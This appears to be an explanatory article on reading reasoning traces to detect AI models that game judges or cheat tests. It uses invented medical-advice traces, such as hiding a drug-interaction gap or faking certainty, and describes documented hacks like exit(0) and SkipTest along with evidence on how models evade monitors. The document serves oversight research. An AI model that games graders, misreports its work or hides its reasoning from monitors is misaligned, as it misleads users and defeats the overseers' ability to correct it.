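# Reading a model's chain of thought for intent to game an AI judge

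## What a reasoning monitor looks for when a model is scored by another model

Chain-of-thought monitoring is a method of supervising language models by reading their reasoning. Many current models write at length before they answer, and this text is called the chain of thought, or reasoning trace. A monitor, usually a second language model, reads the trace and flags signs of misbehaviour. This section covers attempts to game an AI judge, in which a model tries to sway the judge and neglects the task its user set.

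The problem starts in reinforcement learning, where a model produces many answers to a prompt, a grader gives each one a numerical score (the reward), and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The developer's purpose shapes this process only through the reward. In mathematics and programming, the grader can be a program that checks an answer key or runs a test suite. Open-ended tasks such as advice, essays and conversation have no answer key, so developers use another language model, the judge, to score them.

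A judge usually works from a rubric, a written list of criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a weighted sum over the criteria $c_1, \dots, c_K$:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

Here $s$ is the judge's score on one criterion and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. In an invented example, a woman writes that her left calf has been swollen and sore since a long flight two days ago. She takes tablets for high blood pressure and asks whether she can take ibuprofen and wait. The rubric gives four points for raising the possibility of a blood clot, four for telling her to see a doctor the same day, and two for acknowledging what is uncertain. The judge decides how far the answer meets each criterion and adds up the points.

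Developers of large production models already train in roughly this way. Shan and Shao cite technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, though these only partly document the practice. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-play include expressiveness and creativity, which no program can check.

Any grader has flaws, and reward hacking occurs when a model learns to exploit them for reward. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) defines it as achieving high rewards through behaviour that does not match the designers' intentions, and compares it to lying about a birthday in a restaurant to get free cake. When the flaw is in a model judge or its rubric, the behaviour is called judge gaming. Shan and Shao describe several forms of it: padding an answer to look complete, refusing reasonable requests to score well on safety, and repeating the rubric's keywords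 ("I have ensured safety") without doing what they describe. Models also exploit flawed specifications outside coding. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents eight settings, five of them outside coding, in which a model can score highly by unintended means. Every model tested did so at non-negligible rates in most of the eight.

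### Why the score alone cannot reveal gaming

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts:

$$J(x,y,\mathcal{R}) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

The first term, $r_{\text{true}}$, is the true quality of the response. The second, $B$, is the combined effect of the judge's biases, meaning features of a response that change the score without making the response better. The last is random noise, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the rubric. The biases studied include a preference for particular words, blessing phrases, a fixed output format and explicit self-praise, and the training data includes medical questions and general instructions. In these terms, reward hacking is a period of training in which the average of $B$ rises while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays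 flat or falls.

The developer sees only the total score, $J$. If the calf answer scores 8, all eight points may be for sound advice, or six may be for sound advice and two for a confident tone. Over a training run, $J$ can rise steadily while the advice gets worse. Scoring the same answer many times reduces the noise, since random errors average out, but the bias remains because the judge errs in the same direction each time.

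On a programming task, the developer can check quality a second time with tests that the model never saw. For the calf question, the second check has to come from another judge, which has biases of its own, or from a physician, who is slow and expensive at the scale of a training run. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in a controlled experiment by adding a known bias to a judge, but their "clean" score still comes from a language model, so they treat it as an operational reference for quality. The sum is also a simplification, because a firm tone may be partly bias and partly a real service to a worried reader, and nobody has a procedure for separating the two.

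Even if true quality were known, a gap between score and quality could arise because the model manipulated the grader or because it made mistakes that the grader missed. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) illustrates this with three scripted runs of a task in which an agent must reconcile six orders with delivery records. All three runs reached a visible score of 1.0 with true progress of 0.5. In one run, the agent worked through every order but got some wrong. In another, it reconciled three orders and marked all six complete. In the third, it dropped the three unfinished orders from the list that the score counted. Only recalculating the score with the manipulation undone distinguished the honest failure from the other two, and this was possible because the whole task ran in a simulator. Kezendirane notes that even this calculation cannot separate a deliberate shortcut from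 confusion.

Reading the trace can get past both obstacles. If a model writes that it is adding a sentence for the judge's benefit and that the sentence is useless to the patient, the trace already shows that the sentence is meant to raise the score without improving the answer. A monitor can then flag the plan without estimating how good the answer is. OpenAI found that its reasoning models often wrote out such plans in coding tasks, even using the words "Let's hack". In an open-ended task, the monitor still looks for what the model is aiming at, but the task may well affect how often the model writes that aim down, and the method depends entirely on the model doing so.

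### From naming the grader to hiding a defect

Models mention graders in their traces for many reasons. The lines below, all invented for the calf question, are ordered from most innocent to most damning.

| What the trace contains | Invented example | Evidence of gaming? |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the grader | "This will probably be scored against a medical rubric." | No |
| Inferring what the grader wants in order to understand the task | "A grader would expect the danger signs here, so I should tell her when to go to hospital." | Usually not |
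| Meeting a criterion's wording while knowing that its purpose is missed | "There are points for acknowledging uncertainty. 'Every case is different' will get them, though it tells her nothing." | Yes |
| Choosing a persuasive tactic | "I can't tell a clot from a strain on this description, but judges mark firm answers up. I'll say it is definitely a clot and call this a thorough assessment." | Yes |
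| Planning to hide a defect | "I don't know if ibuprofen is safe with her tablets. If I never mention the tablets, the judge probably won't notice." | Yes, the clearest case |

One way to sort such lines is to ask whether the plan would still raise the score if the judge had no bias or noise. If it wouldn't, it is a plan to exploit the judge, however it is worded. Telling the woman when to go to hospital would raise the score because it improves the advice. The stock phrase about every case being different would not raise it, and claiming certainty or not mentioning the tablets would lower it.

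A model can mention its grader without planning to game it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 separates "nominal" grader awareness, where the model just notes that a grader exists, from "exploitative" awareness, where the model considers how the grader will interpret its actions. It reports that most of the awareness found in coding environments was nominal and benign, though this finding rests mainly on readings of the model's internal activations and very little on its written reasoning. Taken literally, the definition of exploitative awareness is broader than gaming, since a model that considers how a grader will read an ambiguous sentence may just rewrite the sentence more clearly. Anthropic's term "grader hacking", which means exploiting model-based graders to get higher reward, is closer to judge gaming.

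Inference about what a grader wants is harder to classify, and it is often legitimate because rubrics are vague. What counts as "helpful", for example, depends on the user's circumstances, which the rubric seldom spells out. Shan and Shao report that even when a rubric describes each level of performance, agreement with human consensus is only moderate, with a rank correlation of 0.3 to 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement. A model that tries to work out what the grader means may want to understand the task or only to raise its score, and the same sentence in its chain of thought can fit either motive.

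Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, use "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. The term includes mistaken guesses about the grader, but excludes cases where the prompt gives all the information about scoring, such as when a model quotes a rubric it was shown. They say that metagaming is not harmful in itself, and that it may be hard to tell whether a model is doing it to achieve some further goal. In one of their tests, which gave the model a chance to falsify a log, the model speculated in its chain of thought that the scoring "uses LLM to evaluate believability". That alone is a guess about a judge, but it would become evidence of gaming if the model then chose its wording to be believable at the expense of truth.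 Motive can also be hard to determine in ordinary work. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of the post described reasoning on tasks like bug-fixing as often similarly preoccupied with what the grader might check, without settling the motive.

No rule will classify every line correctly. "Graders like headings, so I'll add headings" mentions a judge's taste, but the headings may also make the page easier to follow, so a monitor that flags the line will only sometimes be right.

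### How the monitor is built

The usual monitor is a general-purpose language model with a prompt, because a list of suspicious words would make a poor monitor. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that a model in training came to use "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for outside oversight, and that spotting these terms took extensive manual review. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) defines a prompted monitor formally. The monitor receives the task's intent $I$ as a plain-language sentence, the query $q$ and the chain of thought $c$. It returns $Z = 0$ if the model seems to be pursuing the intent and $Z = 1$ if the model seems to be pursuing something else. For the calf question, the intent might read "give accurate advice that lets her decide whether to seek care today".

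Other designs show the monitor more. OpenAI gave GPT-4o a simple prompt and the agent's reasoning, intermediate actions and final outputs. Wang and colleagues supply the prompt, the trace and the final answer, and in one variant the judge's score as well. The final answer shows whether the model carried out its plan, and it can expose a mismatch between what the model wrote in private and what it told the user. On open-ended tasks, however, a monitor that sees the answer may start grading it. Its verdict then depends on one more model's opinion of quality, which reading for intent was meant to avoid.

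The wording of the question can limit that drift or encourage it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) has its monitor check, among other things, whether the response addresses the core question, whether the steps follow logically and whether there are suspicious shortcuts, and then choose between "genuine", "hacking" and "unclear". Those checks suit the mathematics and code they were written for, but applied to medical advice, most of them would assess quality. A labelling prompt in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) is closer to a test for judge gaming because it counts keyword-stuffing and deception aimed at the evaluator as hacks, and an honest attempt at the task as a control. However, it classifies the answer rather than the reasoning.

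*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) uses the strictest of these prompts. It tells the monitor to flag a response only on clear positive evidence in the reasoning, such as an explicit mention of exploiting the reward or the verifier, and lists standard mathematical techniques that are not hacking. The researchers wrote it after an earlier prompt, which they had used with one monitor model, produced many false alarms on ordinary mathematics with another. Anthropic's monitor instead looks for references to guidelines or instructions that do not exist in the task, on the theory that a model that cites an imaginary rule may be thinking about a grader. This detects grader awareness but gives little evidence of motive.

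Some monitors return only a verdict, while others return a suspicion score $m$ between 0 and 1. The developer then flags every trace with $m \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is a chosen threshold. Kezendirane uses a score with $\tau = 0.5$, but applies it to logs of an agent's actions rather than to the agent's reasoning. Its monitor also returns a category, the supporting events and an explanation. The scores are uncalibrated, so 0.5 does not mean an even chance of manipulation. Suppose a monitor gives the invented line about danger signs 0.3, the stock phrase about uncertainty 0.6 and the plan to omit the tablets 0.95. A threshold of 0.5 flags the stock phrase and the omission. Raising it to 0.7 flags only the omission, and lowering it to 0.25 flags all three, including the line in which the model is thinking about danger signs.

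Rewording the prompt can shift this balance as much as moving the threshold. Kezendirane kept the threshold fixed and tested one small monitor with two prompts on the same runs, which included 14 attempted exploits and 35 honest failures. A prompt that defined manipulation by its effect on the score caught 4 of the exploits and flagged none of the failures. A prompt that listed two forbidden actions caught 13 of the exploits but also flagged 20 of the failures. A monitor that returns only yes or no also has an implicit threshold, set by phrases in its prompt such as "clear positive evidence".

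To choose well between such settings, a developer needs examples where the truth is known. Kezendirane could count misses and false alarms because a replay of each run showed what the agent had done. But a replay of the calf question would not show whether the model wrote "every case is different" out of caution or to earn the two points.

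## What flagged and unflagged traces can show

Suppose that a developer runs a reasoning monitor over a model that gives medical advice, and the monitor flags 2.88% of the traces. How much judge gaming this implies depends on four quantities. Let $p$ be the share of answers that game the judge, and $v$ the share of those answers whose traces say so. Let $s$ be the monitor's hit rate on stated gaming, and $f$ its false-alarm rate on everything else, including gaming that the trace never mentions. A share $pv$ of all traces then contains stated gaming, and the flag rate is

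$$F = pv\,s + (1 - pv)\,f = f + pv\,(s - f)$$

Because $p$ and $v$ appear only as a product, a developer who knows $s$ and $f$ exactly can solve for $pv$ but not for $p$ or $v$ separately.

With $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.01$, a flag rate of 2.88% means that $pv = 0.02$. Two invented models fit this equally well. Model A games the judge in 20% of its answers and says so in a tenth of them. Model B games the judge in 2% of its answers and always says so. For 10,000 answers from each, the expected counts are:

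| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that game the judge | 2,000 | 200 |
| Of these, stated in the trace | 200 | 200 |
| Stated gaming flagged | 190 | 190 |
| Silent gaming flagged by accident | 18 | 0 |
| Honest answers flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Total flagged | 288 | 288 |
| Share of all gaming flagged (recall) | 10.4% | 95% |

Recall is $vs + (1-v)f$, so it depends heavily on $v$, which a reader cannot learn from the flag rate or by reading the flagged traces by hand. For each model, a careful reader would find 190 traces with a stated plan and 98 without one. Eighteen of Model A's 98 come from gamed answers, but nothing in their text shows this.

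The flag rate does give a lower bound on $p$. Because $v$ cannot exceed 1, $p$ must be at least $pv$, so both models game the judge in at least 2% of answers. When gaming is rare, this bound is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If $f$ were 0.02 instead of 0.01, the same 2.88% flag rate would give a lower bound of about 0.95%.

People can estimate $s$ and $f$ by reading traces, since the text shows whether a trace states a plan. Estimating $v$ requires finding the gaming that the traces leave out. A developer can therefore run a monitor without labels, but cannot calibrate it without some outside measure of how much gaming there is.

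Published evaluations of monitors get that measure by using cases that can be labeled. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores a monitor by multiplying its true positive rate by its true negative rate, both of which require labeled cases. On that scale, the monitor would score 0.10 on Model A and 0.94 on Model B.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, created their own labels by planting misleading cues in multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If the model switches to A, the cue probably swayed it. This let them measure separately how often six open models mentioned the cue and how often a monitor flagged them. In one example the model openly relied on a misleading cue and the monitor accepted this as reasonable. More often, the monitor flagged models that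 had resisted the cue. Their measure of this error reached 54.7% for Qwen3-14B. It multiplies two average rates, so it only roughly measures false alarms, but a monitor with an $f$ anywhere near that would be useless for finding gaming that occurs in a few per cent of answers. On the calf question, the equivalent error would be flagging a trace in which the model notes that judges like firm answers but admits uncertainty anyway.

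Labels can also come from people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used examples of cheating that staff had identified by hand to check a monitor for cheating in its evaluations, and it still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. This caution is sensible because examples found by people include little of the cheating that people tend to miss, and people would probably miss more on open-ended tasks.

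### When misbehaviour has to pass through the text

There is a theoretical reason to hope that $v$ is high for serious misbehaviour. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token comes from one forward pass, a run through the network with a limited number of steps. When a problem needs more sequential steps than one pass allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and build on them, and a monitor can read those results too.

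Scott Emmons and colleagues made this argument in *When chain of thought is necessary, language models struggle to evade monitors* (2025). *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) summarises it. In earlier experiments, models had followed a hint without mentioning it, but on questions they could answer without written reasoning. The trace could therefore be a rationalisation, written after the model had settled on its answer internally. Emmons and colleagues argued that when the model cannot reach the answer without the trace, that explanation fails and the trace becomes monitorable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) drew a similar distinction.

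How far this protects a developer from judge gaming depends on how much thinking the gaming takes. To invent a clinical study that supports its advice about the swollen calf, a model has to guess what the judge can check, choose details the judge cannot check, and keep them consistent with the rest of the answer. That takes a fair amount of planning, some of which should show in the trace. But a model can sound certain without any planning, as it composes the answer.

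Bürger and colleagues show that the argument also needs a finer notion of necessity, because a model may need the trace for its answer without needing it for the thing the monitor is looking for. They distinguish four levels, which apply to the calf question as follows:

- At level 0, the model could have given the same answer with no trace.
- At level 1, it needs the trace to reach the answer, perhaps to work through the risks of ibuprofen, but a taste for firm language can enter separately when it writes the reply.
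- At level 2, the judge's preferences bias the necessary reasoning itself, for example by tilting each step slightly towards a definite diagnosis, and cannot act separately from it.
- At level 3.m, the model has to spend at least $m$ forward passes in a row mainly on the judge.

Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable only at the last level, when $m$ is large enough. Even there, they make exceptions for models whose training put pressure on their traces, models with strong control over what they write, and models whose reasoning is illegible. They think the experiments by Emmons and colleagues, which found near-perfect monitorability, were very likely at this level.

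Their own experiments looked for failures lower down. In one, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to assign patients to one of ten thyroid conditions using 22 attributes such as age, sex and laboratory values. The researchers removed one attribute at a time and sampled at least a thousand traces with and without it. If $p_{11}$ is the rate of correct answers with the attribute present and $p_{01}$ the rate without it, then the attribute must have influenced at least this fraction of the correct answers:

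$$R = \frac{\max(0,\; p_{11} - p_{01})}{p_{11}}$$

If, say, the model is right 50% of the time when told the patient's sex and 40% of the time otherwise, $R$ is 0.2. At least 20% of the traces behind the correct answers in the first case should then give sex as a reason. The monitorability score is the actual share divided by $R$, capped at 1.

To rule out rationalisation, the researchers kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the right diagnosis without a trace. In those cases the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and a record entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never gave either as a reason. The researchers also took reasoning written without the attribute and added the attribute only at the point where the model settled on its answer. This reproduced about 7% of the effect of sex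 and 14% of the effect of the thyroxine entry, so most of the influence had worked through the reasoning without appearing in it.

This is the closest available evidence on how an unstated preference might behave in a trace, but it is limited evidence about judge gaming. The behaviour was benign, the largest model tested had 31 billion parameters, and it is unknown why the traces didn't mention the attribute. A patient's sex is also given in the prompt, whereas a model usually learns a judge's taste in training. The method compares large sets of traces, so it cannot identify which individual answers the attribute changed. However, $R$ is the kind of outside measure that the flag rate lacks, because it comes from the answers alone.

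### Planning and selection

Judge gaming can arise in at least two ways, which leave different traces. One is deliberate planning, in which the model considers who will score the answer, works out what that judge rewards, and writes the answer to fit. Most of the incriminating lines in the previous section's table came from a model that planned this way.

The other is selection. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely whatever the reason for their scores. Suppose that 5% of a model's answers happen to end with "This covers everything you need to know", and that the judge gives such answers an extra half point on average. Nobody, including the model, has to know this for the phrase to spread. In a simplified picture of training, each update multiplies the probability of an answer by $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If $q_n$ is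 the share of answers with the phrase after $n$ updates, $b$ is the judge's bonus, and the phrase is unrelated to the rest of the score, then

$$\frac{q_n}{1-q_n} = e^{n\eta b}\,\frac{q_0}{1-q_0}$$

With $b = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the phrase goes from 5% of answers to 95% in about 118 updates. The formula has no term for the model's reasoning or its beliefs about a judge. Real training is much messier, but Wang and colleagues studied habits of this sort in their experiments with deliberately biased judges.

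A selected habit is still judge gaming as defined here, because it raises the score through a flaw in the judge. The trace may contain only "I'll end with a reassuring summary", or nothing about the ending. It doesn't show whether the ending would still raise the score under an unbiased judge, and a monitor that tries to work this out may share the judge's bias. The model has no plan to report or conceal, so a monitor that reads for intent correctly finds none.

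If a model plans its gaming, its traces should mention the judge or the rubric near the point where it chooses the tactic. The gaming should also change when the model believes a different judge will score its output, and it should shrink when the model has no room to reason, provided the plan is too long to carry out without written reasoning. If the gaming is instead a selected habit, it should persist through both changes. It might even appear in conversations that no judge will score, if they resemble the training prompts.

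In practice the routes can mix. Training reinforces the trace together with the answer, so if reasoning about judges tends to precede high scores, training will produce more of it. A tactic that begins as a written plan could become a habit, after which the plan adds nothing to the score and the model may stop writing it. A model can also game in both ways at once. Model A's 20% could consist of 2% that it plans and always writes down and 18% that is pure habit. Its $v$ of one-tenth would then involve no concealment, and a better monitor could barely raise recall.

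### How much models can plan without writing

For planned gaming, $v$ depends on models continuing to need to write out their reasoning, and the obvious objection to the necessity argument is that stronger models need to do so less. In *Loss of Oversight*, an AISI report from May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) warned that this basis for monitoring was likely to erode. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published in December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

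One AISI measure is the hardest mathematics a model can do without writing out its working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for models tested earlier.

Part of the cause seems to lie in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without a trace when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some architecture changes also improve reasoning without a trace. The LessWrong user draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought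 monitorability*. Because pretraining aims at better prediction, a developer would have to give up some capability to keep models dependent on written reasoning.

A model's ability to solve a 40-minute mathematics problem without writing out its reasoning is a poor guide to how much it can scheme that way, since planning around a judge is a different skill. But the simplest tactics for gaming a judge probably need very little planning. "Judges prefer firm answers, so sound firm" is a single inference, and models that could solve only the 6-minute problems could presumably make it without writing anything. The recent gains matter more for elaborate schemes, such as the invented clinical study, where the necessity argument was strongest. 凤凰网 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out.

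A model that could plan silently may still write its plan down. Whether it does depends partly on what researchers call controllability, which is how well a model can shape its own trace. In March 2026 OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, which tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired a standard benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain keywords or write only in lower case. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. The accompanying paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 5% of the time with instructions such as reasoning about a genetics problem without the word "chromosome". The models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then continued to break it.

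These results were good news for monitoring, but not all of them have held up. OpenAI found that models' control over their traces fell as they reasoned for longer, and that it fell more than tenfold while one small model went through reinforcement learning on mathematics. By November, Wang, Low and colleagues had reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control. Both findings can be true, since the effect may well depend on what the training rewards, but the earlier one is no longer grounds for expecting that more training generally makes traces harder to control. The range of scores was also incomplete. In a LessWrong shortform post, Vincent Cheng (2026) pointed out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control than any current model. Nobody knew this when it was released because the test did not yet exist. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that recent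 models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when instructed, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

That limit offers less protection against judge gaming than against a long hacking attempt. The reasoning behind a piece of medical advice may run to a few hundred words, and a model might have to omit only one sentence to hide its interest in the judge. But all of these tests told the model what to omit, so they measure whether it can follow that instruction and provide little evidence about whether it would suppress a remark about its judge unprompted. OpenAI did find that telling models about a monitor slightly increased their control over their reasoning. Wang, Low and colleagues call both controllability and unwritten reasoning imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that together they suggest models become harder to monitor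 as they become more capable.

Tests that already contain labelled misbehaviour provide more direct evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that models that thought for longer were easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale it examined did not clearly make monitoring harder. However, the system card for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports a decline in monitorability on OpenAI's standard evaluations, with less incriminating information in the traces than in those of earlier models.

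A developer who sees only flag rates can mistake a decline of this kind for progress. If a model games its judge in 20% of answers and the intent is explicit in half of those traces, the monitor described above flags 10.4% of all its traces. If its successor games the judge just as often but the intent is explicit in only a tenth of those traces, the flag rate falls to 2.88%.

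## Monitoring on coding tasks where cheating can be checked

On coding tasks, researchers can often count how many cheats a monitor caught and how many it missed, which the flag rate alone doesn't show. They can do this because cheating changes the code. A program can search the record of a run for skipped tests or edited test files, which gives researchers labels that don't depend on what the model wrote in its reasoning.

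### OpenAI's monitor for test-cheating

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known count of this kind in March 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They monitored a reasoning model from the same family as o1 and o3-mini during its training. Each task gave the model a code repository and asked it to add a feature so that every unit test (a small program that checks one piece of the code) would pass. The model worked in many steps, alternating written reasoning with opening and editing files.

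During training the model found two exploits that worked in nearly every environment. One used a bug that let the model call `exit(0)`, which ended the program before all the tests had run and still counted as a pass. The other raised an exception called `SkipTest` from outside the testing framework, so the framework skipped the tests. Both spread quickly because they earned high reward for little work, and became rare once staff fixed the bugs. They also left recognisable text in the code, so the researchers could label the runs afterwards with a text search.

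The monitor was GPT-4o, which is weaker at programming than the model it monitored. In the prompt, the researchers presented the run as a student's work and asked whether the student had edited the unit tests, got past them without implementing the feature, or hardcoded part of the program. GPT-4o wrote a short report and then chose between two verdicts. The researchers compared a monitor given the reasoning, tool calls and final output with one given everything except the reasoning. They also tried a smaller monitor, GPT-4o-mini, on the full record. In the table, recall covers only the labelled hacks, and precision is the approximate share of the monitor's flags that the text search confirmed.

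| | GPT-4o, with reasoning | GPT-4o, actions only | GPT-4o-mini, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on `exit(0)` | 93% | 40% | 17% |
| Recall on `SkipTest` | 97% | 80% | 6% |
| Recall on both | 95% | 60% | 12% |
| Precision | 77% | 81% | 83% |

Seeing the reasoning helped most with the `exit(0)` hack, perhaps because ordinary programs also call `exit`. The overall figures imply that GPT-4o with the reasoning caught at least seven in eight of the hacks it missed when it saw only the actions. GPT-4o-mini had low recall, but it often failed to give any verdict, so it may have struggled more with following long prompts than with recognising hacks.

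Some of the traces that the monitor flagged were very explicit about cheating. In one, the model judged a file reader too hard to write in full, noted that calling `sys.exit(0)` would end the tests gracefully, and added, "This is unnatural but tests might pass." In another, it noticed that the tests checked only one function, considered that it could "fudge" the solution, and made a function called `verify` always return true. In a third run, the model made several honest attempts, and after they failed, it wrote code that returned the error codes the tests expected.

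Baker and colleagues suggest that such plans appear in the text because training reinforces them along with the exploit. A model that has just written that it will try to skip some tests is more likely to skip them than to write a real solution, so if skipping earns reward, training also makes the model more likely to write the plan.

The precision figures are hard to convert into a false-alarm rate because the text search detected only two hacks, so it counted correct flags for other hacks as errors. Those other hacks included writing empty stand-ins for functions that the tests barely covered, decompiling a reference solution left in the environment, and reading the expected values out of the test files at run time. In one run, the model replaced pandas, a data-analysis library, with a fake version. The true precision was therefore above 77%, though nobody measured by how much.

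Precision also depends on how common cheating is, and it was very common during this training run. If 2,000 of 10,000 runs contained one of the two hacks, the monitor, with 95% recall and 77% precision, would flag 1,900 of them and about 568 other runs. If all 568 were errors, the false-alarm rate would be 7.1%. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, a monitor looking for gaming that occurs in only 2% of runs would catch 190 cases and raise about 695 false alarms, so only about a fifth of its flags would be right. This is a pessimistic reading of the data, but it shows why 77% precision on a widespread exploit is a poor guide to precision on a rare one.

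The monitor missed some of the hacks because it misjudged them. Baker and colleagues print one missed example of each exploit, and in both, GPT-4o had identified what the model did. It excused the call to `exit(0)` because the model had also implemented some of the feature correctly, and the skipped tests because it classed them as covering only optional features. A stricter prompt or a majority vote over several verdicts might have caught both.

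The monitor with 95% recall could see the code as well as the reasoning, so that figure doesn't show how often the reasoning alone reveals a hack. In a second experiment that came closer to measuring this, the researchers trained a less advanced model on tasks where it could edit the unit tests, although the prompt told it not to. They labelled a run as cheating if the code passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. This time GPT-4o saw only the reasoning, and its recall was almost perfect about halfway through the model's training. That held as long as training didn't penalize the reasoning, a condition the next section discusses.

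Both experiments measured recall on exploits the researchers already knew how to find. They hadn't come across many hacks that the monitor missed, but they describe this as anecdotal and hadn't studied it systematically.

### Exploits that models learn without mentioning them

A second set of experiments from 2025 found that reasoning traces revealed far less. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted six kinds of hint in prompts and checked whether a model that used a hint acknowledged it in its reasoning. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), which reviews the work, the models disclosed their use of a hint in well under 20% of cases. Reinforcement learning on outcomes improved disclosure at first, but the gains soon levelled off. The models also learned reward hacks without mentioning them in their reasoning,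 even though nobody had trained them against a monitor. Chen and colleagues concluded that monitoring can flag bad behaviour but cannot rule it out.

Chen and colleagues got this figure by counting admissions in the text, whereas OpenAI's 95% came from its main experiment, which counted verdicts from a monitor that could also see the code. That monitor could catch a hack the model never described as one. But OpenAI's second experiment also relied on the reasoning alone, so the difference in scoring can't explain the whole gap.

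The tasks probably explain more of it. A model can follow a hint planted in the prompt in a single step, without writing anything down. To cheat on a repository's tests, it has to find out what they check and then build something that gets past them. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, makes a similar distinction and reports that models often hack without stating the intent in "more direct scenarios". If so, both results fit the argument that misbehaviour shows up in a trace when the model needs the trace to carry it out.

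In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model receives a buggy program and some visible tests, and earns reward for passing them. The model can cheat simply by returning a lookup table that pairs each test input with its expected output, while its reasoning describes a genuine search for the bug. The researchers count how many solutions are lookup tables, and how many of those also have lookup code in the reasoning. When the reasoning contains no lookup code, someone who reads only the reasoning could mistake the solution for an honest repair.

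Yan and Hewitt studied hacks that a model learns from the reward alone, without any hint in the prompt. They trained three open models, two versions of gpt-oss and one of Nemotron, twice each from the same starting point, once with a reward that matched the task and once with a flawed one. On the coding task, the prompt asked for a correct solution, but the flawed reward went only to code that passed at least one of ten tests and failed at least one. On another task, the prompt set a word limit, but the flawed reward went only to answers that exceeded it. A third task trained the model to act as a judge that favoured one company's answers, so it did not involve gaming a judge.

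With the flawed rewards, the models exploited the scoring in 59% to 67% of coding answers and in at least 93% of answers on the other two tasks. The monitor model, gpt-5.6-luna, saw the reasoning but not the answer, and flagged only 18% of these hacks on average. On the length task, the models mostly reasoned about how to stay within the word limit, but their answers could run to three times the limit.

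The coding results varied widely between training runs. When the reasoning included a draft of the program, the monitor could check it and find the fault. But in some runs, the gpt-oss models' reasoning shrank to short phrases such as "Output code", which gave the monitor nothing to check. A weaker monitor scored only slightly worse overall, so a better monitor could not have made up for much of what the reasoning left out.

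These exploits look more like habits selected by training than plans. The setup is artificial, since few developers would reward a model for writing bugs on purpose. It is also harsh, because the reward directly contradicts the prompt. However, when Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, so that the reward no longer contradicted it, monitorability on the length task stayed about as low on average.

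They also tried to restore the missing information. After a first training run, they gave another language model a sample of outputs with their rewards and asked it to describe what the reward favoured. They kept the description that most improved an untrained model's score, then repeated the training with that description added to half of the attempts at each prompt. The updates, however, trained the model to produce the resulting reasoning from the prompt without the description. Afterwards the monitor flagged 85% of hacks, and in some coding traces the model wrote that it needed to produce a buggy solution. The models still hacked in 79% of answers, down from 87%. On the judge task, the monitor also began to flag models that had learned the correct reward. Still, the procedure requires only outputs and scores, which a developer who trains with a model judge already has, and no advance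 knowledge of the flaw.

### Scoring monitorability

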